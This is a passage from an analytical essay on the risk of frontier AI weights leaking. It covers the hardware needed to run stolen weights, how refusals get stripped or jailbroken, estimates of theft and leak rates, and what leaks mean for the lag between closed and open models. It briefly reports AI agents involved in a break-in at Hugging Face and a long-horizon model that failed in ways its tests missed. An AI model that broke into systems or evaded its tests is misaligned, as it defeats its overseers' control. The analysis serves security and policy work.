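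The comparison with EternalBlue fails in several ways, most importantly because people could repair the software it attacked. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the tool became public, so anyone who had installed the update was safe from it. Nobody can send an update to thousands of private copies of a model. Defenders could still fix the individual flaws that a leaked model found, and would have a head start if its developer had already used it to look for them. But there is no comparable patch for a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon.

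Stolen weights would lose their value much faster than the NSA's hacking tools did. EternalBlue was still dangerous several years after the NSA found the flaw it exploited, because the agency did not tell Microsoft about the flaw for most of that time. Frontier weights lose most of their advantage once open-weight models catch up, so a second theft would have to come soon after the first to make much difference to the public.

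WannaCry was also less than 4 megabytes and ran on the ordinary office computers it infected. A frontier model is perhaps a million times larger, and anyone who wants to use it has to provide the hardware.

### How much hardware a leaked model would need

To run a model at a useful speed, people normally keep all its weights in the memory of graphics processors or similar chips. If a model has $N$ weights and each takes up $b$ bits, the weights need

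$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes. Developers and hobbyists often store weights in 4 bits each, as the miqu leaker's copy roughly did, so a model needs about half a byte per weight. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA then takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A standard server holds eight of them, or 1,128 gigabytes in all, so it has room for a trillion-weight model and for the work the model does.

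Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their frontier models. The numbat upload, which was probably a hoax, supposedly had about 14 trillion weights. A real model of that size would take up 7 terabytes at 4 bits a weight and fill the memory of about 50 H200s.

Holding the weights in memory is the minimum requirement for running a model. The model also has to store information about each conversation while it answers, and the processors have to exchange data quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. Before its release, Northflank, a cloud company, calculated that they would take up at least 1.4 terabytes. The files came to 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stored some weights at higher precision, according to a user's comment on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page. Twelve H200s have just enough memory to hold the files, but NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*,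 describes a configuration with 32 H200s for a single copy.

Running a model takes fewer chips if the chips are newer. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, the easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips. It takes at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips.

Rental prices vary a lot. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists an H200 at $4.59 an hour, or $2.29 for capacity the company can take back at short notice, and says the largest cloud companies charge about $10. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) found prices in July from $3.49, its own rate, to almost $7. Both companies rent out processors, so they have an interest in these comparisons, but their figures roughly agree. The table uses $4.59. Its processor count for the 14-trillion-weight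 model is only a rough guess, based on the number of processors per weight in NVIDIA's guide for Kimi K3.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits a weight | H200s that can hold the weights | H200s for practical use | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 3.5 GB | 1, or a laptop | 1, or a laptop | $110 |
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 0.5 TB | 4 | 8 | $880 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1.4 TB | 10 | 32 | $3,500 |
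| Hypothetical model, 14 trillion weights | 7 TB | 50 | 160 | $17,600 |

Few individuals would pay these prices for long, but many organisations could. RAND puts a criminal syndicate's budget for one operation at $1 million, which would pay for the largest model in the table for about eight weeks. A group that only wanted the model for a few days of planning would need far less.

Finding the processors may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that companies had sold out of processors for short-term rental early in the year, and that the price of one-year contracts for the H100, the H200's predecessor, rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Jarvislabs warns that processors listed as "available" often have a waiting list. A request for 160 connected processors at short notice would also attract more attention than a request for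 one.

A criminal might avoid the cost of running a leaked model by using someone else's copy. Attackers already search the internet for unprotected AI models and use them at the owner's expense, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). If an enthusiast put a leaked model on an open server, others would probably find it.

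A model can also be run more slowly and cheaply from a server's ordinary memory. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to produce each token. At 4 bits a weight that is 52 gigabytes, so a server whose memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most about ten tokens a second. That is fast enough for one patient person but very slow for an AI agent working through a long task. A server with enough memory still costs far more than a home computer, and the method would be slower for a leaked model that used more of its weights for each token.

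### What a bare copy lacks

A leaked file would probably lack the provider's filters and monitoring, as well as the software that connects the model to search engines and other programs. Its holder also could not ask the provider's staff to fix faults.

The most important safety concern is that model weights come without the filters in the developer's service, and a criminal would not add their own. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-weight model, Mistral Large 4, in autumn 2026. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports the company's claim that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests, more than any other open-weight model. But Mistral also warned that the protections built into its own service do not come with the download, and that anyone who runs the model has to supply their own.

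A leaked model's trained refusals would not last long either, since hobbyists already remove them from open-weight models. Unskilled users would benefit too, because one skilled person can publish an altered version for everyone else. Even without altering the weights, the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to abandon its restrictions in about a week, CBS News reported. Developers who plan to publish a model can test beforehand how easily other people could undo its safety training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, according to Zhang. The developer of a closed model has less reason to run such tests because it expects to keep its filters in front of the model.

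The missing software is the bigger obstacle to using stolen weights. Weights do nothing until a program carries out the right calculations with them in the right order, and new models often need new programs. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes this work for Kimi K3, whose unusual design broke most of the assumptions built into existing software. The LMSYS developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia and had their program ready on the day the weights came out. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot also wrote code for vLLM before the release and published some of its own infrastructure with the weights, including tools for running AI agents at scale.

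Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* shows what can go wrong when hosting a model. Baseten, a hosting company, received the weights early, but its software still had to split text into tokens exactly as Moonshot's did, mark where each speaker's turn began, and recognise when the model was asking to use a tool. Its engineers found that most quality problems come from this surrounding software, though people usually blame quantisation. Moonshot supplies tests that hosts can use to check that they are running Kimi models correctly. People who downloaded a leaked model would have no such tests, and might judge the model much worse than it is, as LLaMA's first users did.

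The experience of Umans, a small self-funded company, suggests that these problems would not delay people for long. According to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the company had only the public download, with no early access or agreement with Moonshot. It had Kimi K3 running for customers before the end of release day and made it generally available within a week. Its smallest working set-up, 16 B200 processors, could safely handle just two long-running agent sessions at a time, so the company soon moved to better hardware. Umans credits the free programs that already supported Kimi K3 on release day, but those programs would not support a leaked model with an unfamiliar design.

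How soon people could run a leaked model would depend on its design. If it resembled a published model, as miqu did, existing programs would run it within days. If it was very different, skilled people would have to work out its calculations from the names and sizes of the tables in the file, which might take weeks. AI models that write code would shorten the work. If the thief also took the developer's software, most of the delay would disappear.

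Users could make up much of the remaining loss with free programs that give a model access to a web browser or a command line. The leaked source code of Claude Code shows how Anthropic does this for programming. Updates are harder to replace, because the developer's improvements to the model would go only to its paying customers. A leaked model would slowly fall behind the official one, although people who held the weights could retrain it for their own purposes.

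### Who would have the model, and when

Most people use very large open-weight models through a hosting company rather than downloading them. The company has the processors and spreads the cost over many customers. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for a million tokens of input and $15 for a million tokens of output, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Dieu and Murthy (2026), in *Under the Hood*, report that DigitalOcean, a cloud company, also launched it that day. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst named Chan said that publishing weights "unlock[s] all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built.

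Established companies would not provide that help for a leaked model. Kimi K3's licence requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and the newsletter Interconnected points out that nearly all cloud platforms that resell models earn more than that. These companies have contracts, offices and bank accounts, and a developer could sue them for hosting its leaked model. Many also sell that developer's other models or rent data centres to it. Ordinary people would therefore be unable to use a leaked trillion-weight model in the usual way, at least through reputable companies.

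In the first week after a leak, the main limit would be download time. A 7-terabyte file takes almost 16 hours on a connection of one gigabit a second, and six and a half days on one of 100 megabits. Thousands of people might start downloading, but many would give up or store files they could not use. Probably only dozens or low hundreds of people and organizations would have a complete copy and be able to run it, including state agencies, security researchers, technically skilled companies willing to take the legal risk, and perhaps a few well-funded criminal groups. If the model had only about a trillion weights, anyone who could rent a single server could run it, and the number might reach the thousands.

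Over the following months, the model would spread to people with less money and skill. Someone would fix the software, publish versions with fewer bits per weight, and remove the refusals. Small hosts in countries where the developer could not easily sue might sell access. People could also use the leaked model to train much smaller ones, and no provider could block their accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do to people who distill their models. These small models would be weaker than the original, but they would be the first result of the leak that most individuals could run on their own computers.

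The time gained by a leak would therefore differ greatly between users. Suppose an equally good open-weight model comes out four months after the leak. A criminal group that gets the leaked model working in ten days gains more than three and a half months, while someone who waits three months for an illegal hosting service gains one month. The hardware barrier protects best against the many people who might do minor harm with a frontier model, and least against the organised groups most able to do serious harm.

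## How likely is it that frontier weights reach the public early?

A leak gives outsiders a head start only if several things happen in a row. Nobody seems to have published a probability for the whole sequence, so anyone who wants an estimate has to combine estimates for each step.

### From a developer's servers to the public

For frontier weights to reach the public early, all of the following must happen:

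1. Someone obtains the weights of a frontier model.
2. The copy is complete and works.
3. The person who has it, or someone who later gets it, publishes it.
4. Enough people can run the model for publication to matter.
5. Nobody has yet released an equally good open-weight model.

Let $A$ be the expected number of times a year that someone obtains frontier weights from any developer. Let $c$, $p$, $r$ and $e$ be the chances of the copy working, of publication, of enough people running the model, and of all this happening in time, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The expected number of early leaks a year is

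$$A \times c \times p \times r \times e.$$

The leak rate is $A \times c \times p$. Multiplying it by $r$ and $e$ excludes leaks that hardly anyone could use and those that came too late. States would usually hide stolen weights, while activists would publish them, so it is best to calculate the product for each kind of thief and add the results.

Hardware and timing are the best understood parts. Hardware costs would stop most individuals but few organised groups, so $r$ is close to 1 for the users people worry about most.

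Whether a leak is early depends on how long the thief waits to publish. An insider who publishes frontier weights at once is always early, because a model is no longer at the frontier once open-weight developers have matched it. Suppose instead that a criminal group steals a model at a random moment during a five-month lag, spends three months looking for a buyer, then gives up and publishes. The leak is early only if the theft happened in the first two months, which has a 40% chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the lag is about six months and has been for several years, which would raise the chance to 50%. Thieves may also steal earlier than this example assumes, since Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model before its release.

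There is much less evidence about whether a thief would get a working copy. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu had been given working files, but a hacker can take only the files they find. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, was hacked twice in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a small set of accounts. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), these included the unfinished weights of a few customers' models. Unfinished weights can still be useful if training was nearly over, but weights from early in training are of little use.

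The Fireworks case is also relevant to whether thieves publish stolen weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a financially motivated group was behind the first break-in. Fireworks linked both break-ins to "LLMJacking", a wider trade in which criminals steal the credentials a business uses to access AI models and resell that access while the business pays the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A group that can earn money this way has little need to publish anyone's weights, and neither Greig nor Claims Journal reports that the Fireworks intruders did so. This is only one case, though, and unfinished models would attract far less attention than a frontier model.

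The least understood part is how often anyone obtains frontier weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, call the risk "poorly understood". Their success figures assume the attacker is already inside, so they give no yearly rate of theft.

### What a clean record since 2023 can show

Public leaks of frontier models are hard to miss, so we can count them directly. The count is still zero for developers that keep their weights private. The Fireworks breach does not change this, because the company hosts other people's models and nobody has reported that the hackers reached a closed frontier model.

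Zero leaks does not mean zero risk. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out how high a rate could be when an event has not happened yet. Suppose that leaks happen at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. By convention, a rate is too high to be believable if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting

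$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$$

gives $\lambda T = 2.996$, so the highest believable rate is about $3/T$. The 3 in this formula gives the rule its name.

Observing six closed developers from March 2023 to the start of December 2026 gives about 22 developer-years. The upper bound is therefore 3/22, or about 0.14 leaks a year for each developer and 0.8 a year for all six. Counting only three developers would double the bound for each but leave the total at 0.8, because the total depends only on the length of the period, three and three-quarter years. Starting the count in June 2020, when OpenAI first let customers use GPT-3, would lower the total to about 0.46, though thieves had less reason to want the weights then.

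The bound does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.8. It means that a higher rate would have left a clean record less than one time in twenty. Many lower rates fit the record comfortably:

| Leaks a year, all developers | Average wait for a leak | Chance of no leak since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 96% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 69% |
| 0.3 | 3 years and 4 months | 32% |
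| 0.8 | 15 months | 5% |

This record would be unsurprising whether leaks happen once a century or once every three or four years. It favours the lower rate by only about three to one.

Not everyone would count zero leaks. In 2024 RAND wrote that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leak involving one of the most capable models of its time, presumably meaning LLaMA and miqu. If LLaMA counts, the simplest estimate is one leak in 3.75 years, or 0.27 a year, and the upper bound rises to about 1.3 a year. But LLaMA was well behind the best closed models, and Meta had sent it to outsiders, so its leak is weak evidence about companies that do not share their weights.

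The clean record is even weaker evidence about theft than about leaks. If the public learned of only one theft in four, the same calculation would allow more than three thefts of frontier weights a year. But thefts that stay secret do not count towards the leak rate.

A more serious problem is that the rule assumes a constant rate. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model that could complete its simulated attack on a corporate network, and both attackers and defenders have had new tools since then. If only the eight months since April resemble the future, the upper bound is 3 divided by two-thirds of a year, or 4.5 leaks a year, which rules out almost nothing.

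### When developers hand out copies

Developers that give weights to outsiders have a very different record. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied, much as it later did with LLaMA. In *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights public by the start of 2023. The median of 57 forecasters was 1%, and the answer was no. About two months after that deadline, LLaMA leaked, a week after Meta announced it. Mistral's model leaked four months after the company finished pretraining it.

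Two leaks in three cases is not a reliable estimate of the leak rate, because the sample is biased. People remember these models because they leaked or because forecasters had asked whether they would, and other developers may have shared weights privately without a leak. OPT-175B was also a less tempting target than LLaMA because it was far too big for a home computer, while LLaMA came in a version small enough for a laptop.

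Even so, a frontier developer that sent its weights to hundreds of researchers could no longer judge its risk of a leak by the clean record of companies that don't. The risk for copies in cloud data centres and on customers' own servers is probably somewhere in between.

### Published forecasts

Forecasting platforms have several questions about stolen weights, but most have too few participants to be useful. The busiest, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, is on Manifold, where people bet play money. The answer is yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. In May 2026, 36 traders put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 41%.

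A probability $P$ over $t$ years corresponds to a constant rate of $-\ln(1-P)/t$. With a little under eight months left, 41% implied about 0.8 disclosed thefts a year. Two automated traders that explained their bets gave probabilities of 18% and about 25%, which imply roughly 0.3 and 0.4 a year. One of them noted that an attacker has to succeed and take weights, not merely code or documents, and that the company has to admit it. None of the four companies had disclosed such a theft by the start of December, which fits the lower estimates better, though one outcome cannot show which estimate was right.

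The question differs from the leak rate because a theft would count even if the model were old or the thief never published the weights. An employee who posted the weights online would probably not count, since that is hardly a cyberattack. If 5% to 20% of disclosed thefts led to publication, 0.3 to 0.8 thefts a year would mean 0.015 to 0.16 leaks a year.

In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance in early September that someone would confirm that OpenAI's agents had taken any of the company's weights during the July break-in at Hugging Face. This forecast cannot be turned into a yearly rate because it covers a single event and leaves out a theft that nobody ever confirms.

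Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* has the most careful rules. The stolen model must have taken more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, its developer must earn more than $500 million a year, and a government, the victim or a major security company must name the thief as Russian. A partly trained model counts if at least 70% of its training was complete. The market showed 50% in December 2025, but it had only three traders and such markets usually start at 50%, so the figure is very weak evidence of the actual probability.

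The forecasting questions closest to the leak rate offer no usable estimates. One on Metaculus asks whether the weights of any frontier laboratory's AI system will be leaked or stolen before 2030. When it appeared in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* in December 2024, it had six forecasters and showed no combined forecast. Manifold users have asked in which year a major American company will lose control of its frontier weights, but that question shows no estimate either. Of these questions, only Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* requires the weights to be publicly downloadable, but it concerns a small model that runs on phones, and it attracted two traders.

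No survey seems to have asked experts for the yearly probability that frontier weights reach the public early. RAND's experts scored single operations, and nobody can convert those scores into a yearly rate without knowing how many operations attackers attempt. The laboratories have described the attackers they expect to stop, but none appears to have published the probability that its defenses will fail.

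Security researchers are pessimistic, but they usually discuss whether a determined state could steal the weights. The speaker in *Security* said that frontier laboratories are not protected against states that make them a priority. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, argued that the problem could be solved, but compared it with protecting the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, and China still stole many of the plans. The example supports a high estimate for secret theft by states, but it is poor evidence about whether stolen weights would be published, because China used the plans to build a similar fighter of its own.

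The same distinction applies to AI 2027, a detailed story that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the story, China steals the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain in February 2027 for its own researchers to use. OpenBrain then closes many of its fast outgoing internet connections, which makes its next model much harder to steal. The supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) extends RAND's security levels to cover research secrets as well as weights, and forecasts how well leading American and Chinese companies will protect both.

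A scenario describes one way events could go, but does not establish how likely they are. The theft is set in February 2027, which has not arrived, so nobody can yet check whether it happens. Even if it happened as described, it would not be a public leak unless somebody later published the stolen weights.

### A range for the leak rate

A reasonable range is 0.01 to 0.3 leaks a year across all closed frontier developers, or about a 1% to 26% chance of at least one leak in any year. The inputs in the table are judgements, chosen to fit each group's defences and motives. The third column is the chance that the copy works and someone publishes it.

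| Who takes the weights | Times a year | Chance that a working copy becomes public | Leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 0.1 to 1 | 1% to 5% | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Criminal groups | 0.01 to 0.25 | 20% to 40% | 0.002 to 0.10 |
| Insiders and others with access | 0.01 to 0.2 | 50% to 75% | 0.005 to 0.15 |
| All | 0.12 to 1.45 | | 0.008 to 0.30 |

The low end assumes that current defences work roughly as the companies claim, so that states steal weights about once a decade and keep them secret, criminals almost never get in, and software stops nearly all employees from copying the files. The high end assumes that a state obtains frontier weights every year, AI tools let a criminal group succeed about once in four years, and someone with legitimate access takes a copy every five years. States account for most thefts at both ends, but insiders account for about half or more of leaks,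 so an estimate of how often China or Russia could steal a model is a poor guide to the leak rate.

The high end is below the statistical bound of 0.8 because a rate that high would mean criminals or insiders publishing a frontier model almost every year, and none has done so since 2023. The high end could still be too low if hacking becomes much easier.

Some leaks would come too late to matter. If 30% of leaks that start with states, half of those that start with criminals and all of those that start with insiders were early, both ends of the range would fall by about a quarter, which is small compared with the thirtyfold difference between them.

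The absence of leaks so far can help choose a number within the range. If someone considered the two ends, 0.01 and 0.3 leaks a year, equally likely before looking at the record, three and three-quarter years without a leak would shift the odds to about three to one in favour of the low end. The expected rate would then be about 0.08 a year, or one leak every twelve years. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower, because the result depends heavily on the starting odds and the calculation gives years before AI systems could hack well the same weight as 2026.

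Developers' choices could change the rate of early releases faster than anything attackers do. Sending weights to more customers' buildings, government sites or outside researchers would make leaks like LLaMA's more likely. An independent audit showing that a company had reached RAND's SL4 would justify lowering the estimated risk of theft by criminals and insiders at that company. The release of an open-weight model that can break into well-defended networks would raise the estimated risk from criminals, because no provider could cut off their access to it.

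A confirmed leak in the coming year would change the estimate far more than another year without one. The odds are now three to one for the low end. A leak would shift them to about nine to one for the high end, while a year without a leak would only raise them to four to one for the low end.

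## What does the possibility of a leak do to arguments that rely on the lag?

The buffer argument relies on a fixed lag, currently about four months, during which only people a provider can supervise have the newest capabilities. If frontier weights leak somewhere between once a century and once every three years, the buffer usually lasts the full lag, but a leak occasionally ends it early and without notice. How much that matters depends on how long a delay people want and what they want it for.

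### The average buffer

Let $L$ be the lag and $T$ the time from a closed model's release until its weights leak. The real buffer is the shorter of the two. If leaks happen at a constant rate of $r$ a year, the chance of no leak by time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$. Adding up that chance over the whole lag gives the average buffer:

$$\int_0^L e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-rL}}{r}.$$

The chance of a leak during the lag is $1 - e^{-rL}$, where $r$ is the number of leaks a year and $L$ is the lag in years. At 0.1 leaks a year, a four-month lag has about a 3% chance of a leak, and the average buffer falls by two days, from 4 months to 3.9. The table also shows a two-year delay and two higher leak rates. A rate of 0.3 is the top of the range estimated for closed developers, and 0.8 is the highest rate that is still believable given the clean record since 2023.

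| Delay | Leaks a year | Chance of a leak during the delay | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.1 | 3% | 3.9 months |
| 4 months | 0.3 | 10% | 3.8 months |
| 4 months | 0.8 | 23% | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 18% | 21.8 months |
| 2 years | 0.3 | 45% | 18.0 months |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 80% | 12.0 months |

Leaks take little time off a short lag, because a leak has to happen within a few months to matter, and even then the public gets the model only a couple of months early on average. The average loss is roughly $rL^2/2$, where $r$ is the leak rate and $L$ is the delay without a leak, so it grows with the square of the delay. At 0.1 leaks a year, a two-year delay is six times as long as a four-month one but loses 34 times as much time.

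Better security therefore matters more when the lag is long. Halving the leak rate from 0.1 to 0.05 adds one day to the average buffer if the lag is four months, and about a month if it is two years. The present lag depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up, and nobody chose it. A two-year lag would require a deliberate policy, such as a law against publishing the strongest weights, and that policy would depend heavily on how well companies guard their weights.

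Even at 0.8 leaks a year, a longer delay gives more time on average. But the average buffer cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 15 months at that rate, no matter how long a government tries to hold a capability back.

The table probably overstates the risk that a brand-new capability will leak, since $r$ counts leaks from every closed developer. If only one company has a model that can do something dangerous, only that company's weights matter until a rival catches up. But anyone who relies on the lag as a standing policy relies on it again with every new model. At 0.1 leaks a year, the chance of at least one leak is 3% in any four months but 26% over three years.

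### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts time from release day, but someone could take the weights as soon as training ends. According to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that was more powerful than any model OpenAI had released. The newsletter also mentioned ten mathematical results from Astra, an internal OpenAI model that customers could not use until September.

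Let $D$ be the time that a model spends inside the company before release. The average buffer, still counted from release day, becomes

$$e^{-rD} \times \frac{1 - e^{-rL}}{r}.$$

With three months of private use, a four-month lag and 0.1 leaks a year, outside defenders' expected head start is 3.8 months, only slightly less than without the private use. But there is a 2.5% chance that the model leaks before they can use it at all. If a company kept a model to itself for a year, and open-weight developers needed another four months to match it, the chance of a leak before then would be 12%.

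Governments can also keep a model from customers for longer. In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 worldwide again until 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Such an order binds the developer and its customers but has no effect on someone who already holds the weights.

The formula also assumes that the leak rate does not depend on the length of the delay. In Commey's model, adversaries try harder to get a capability the more they value access to it, so a longer delay would attract more attempts. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more generally that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unsupervised channels. His best evidence is that, despite American export controls, one network smuggled at least $160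 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Weights are easier to copy than processors but much harder to reach, so the comparison shows only that people will put great effort into getting what they are not allowed to buy. If moving from a four-month lag to a two-year delay tripled the leak rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the average buffer would be 18 months instead of almost 22.

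Leaks may also cluster. Suppose that leaks come only in groups of three, because one flaw in a shared cloud service exposes three developers. At an average of 0.1 leaks a year, there would be one group every 30 years on average, and the chance of one falling in a given four-month lag would be only 1.1%. The average buffer would look better than if leaks came one at a time, but each event would be worse, because the public would get three leading models at once.

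The average buffer is a poor guide when most of the harm comes from the worst cases. If defenders need three months to repair their systems and the buffer lasts 3.9 months on average, there is still a 2.5% chance that the weights leak before they finish at 0.1 leaks a year, and an 18% chance at 0.8 leaks a year. Commey's model accounts for this by letting harm grow faster than the attackers' advantage and by adding a one-off harm for weights that nobody can recall. A small chance of a leak can therefore matter a great deal for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, but hardly at all for one that writes convincing spam.

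### Reckless users, defenders and early warnings

People rely on the lag to keep reckless users on weaker models, to give defenders time, and to find new dangers in closed models before anyone can use such models without supervision. A leak would undermine some of these purposes more than others.

The benefit of keeping reckless users on weaker models depends on how far behind the frontier they are on average. If they are a few months behind for most of every year, most of the benefit remains even if they occasionally get a leaked model. Suppose the lag is four months and every leaked model is brand new. At 0.1 leaks a year, uncontrolled users would have weights better than any open release about 3% of the time, and at 0.8 leaks a year, about 23%. These are upper limits because some leaked models would be older. A bigger problem for this argument than leaks is that reckless people can also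 use closed models until a provider notices them.

The argument that the lag gives defenders time depends on advance warning. Defenders who know roughly when open-weight models will match today's frontier can repair the most important systems first and schedule the rest. They get no such notice of a leak, so a plan that leaves a vital repair until the fourth month could fail even if the average lag hardly changes.

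Commey worked out the chance that defenders finish in time. If they take $1/\mu$ years on average, adversaries find another route to the capability at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the model becomes public after $\tau$ years, the chance is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries given unlimited time, and the second accounts for the deadline. The table applies the formula, treating leaks as the only early route and the arrival of an equally good open-weight model as the deadline.

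| Defenders' average time | Deadline | No leaks | 0.1 leaks a year | 0.8 leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| 1 year | 4 months | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 86% | 81% | 54% |

With a four-month lag, the defenders' speed matters much more than the leak rate. If they need a year on average, they will probably not finish in time whether or not anything leaks. With a two-year lag, they would usually finish in time, but frequent leaks would remove much of the benefit of the longer lag.

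A repair protects users only once it is installed. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The model could locate the flaws from the fixes, which were already public. A company that uses a closed model to find and repair flaws can therefore reveal them to attackers who have only an open model, so it has to get the update to its users quickly.

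A leak least weakens the argument that the lag lets closed models reveal dangers first. When Epoch AI published an early study of the lag in 2024, TIME described the lag as a window in which policymakers and laboratories could assess frontier capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why the warning tends to come from the biggest companies. As training becomes more efficient, the developer that spends the most on computing reaches a given capability first, and one with a moderate budget reaches it later.

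*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few of its staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. If the model's weights had leaked the following week, OpenAI would still have known what to look for and could have told everyone else.

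The knowledge survives a leak only if the developer has already looked for the danger, and it helps outsiders only if the developer tells them. If an untested model leaked, strangers would discover what it could do at the same time as the company. To protect its business, a company might also keep quiet about a dangerous ability.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who doubted the predictions of misuse after LLaMA leaked, think governments should not rely on limiting powerful AI to a few actors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call this approach *nonproliferation* and argue that shocks "such as model weights being leaked" can defeat it because it depends on a single chokepoint. They also worry that it draws attention away from defences closer to where the harm would occur.

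They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from attacks. Their later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, suggests using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying security experts to report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. Most of these measures would work equally well against an attacker with a leaked model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

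Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, because it gives defenders time. But they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and conclude that preparation is the urgent priority. They warn that if governments neglect it, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

Their belief that the lag is only a few months weakens their point about brittleness. If the lag is four months, leaks at the rates considered likely would shorten it by less than a week on average. Brittleness is a serious objection to a ban meant to last for years, which is mainly what they oppose. Their stronger point is that a government that does nothing during the lag will be unprepared when it ends, whether through a leak or an ordinary open-weight release.

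One reply is that resilience takes time, and restriction is one way to get it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments are bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience needs, but point out that computer security has survived a similar change. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. That is encouraging for software but is weak evidence about biology, where defenders can't simply repair what is under attack.

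Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case two years earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses, so society should complement restrictions by working to reduce the harm a capability does at any given level of spread.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives the lag a larger role in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the US power grid. The frontier gets more expensive every year, so a government can watch the few companies that work there. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on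 a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping such a capability from everyone indefinitely would take increasingly invasive surveillance.

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. She supports modest delays that lengthen it, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed. She also wants better forecasts, because the buffer starts when people can clearly see that a capability is coming.

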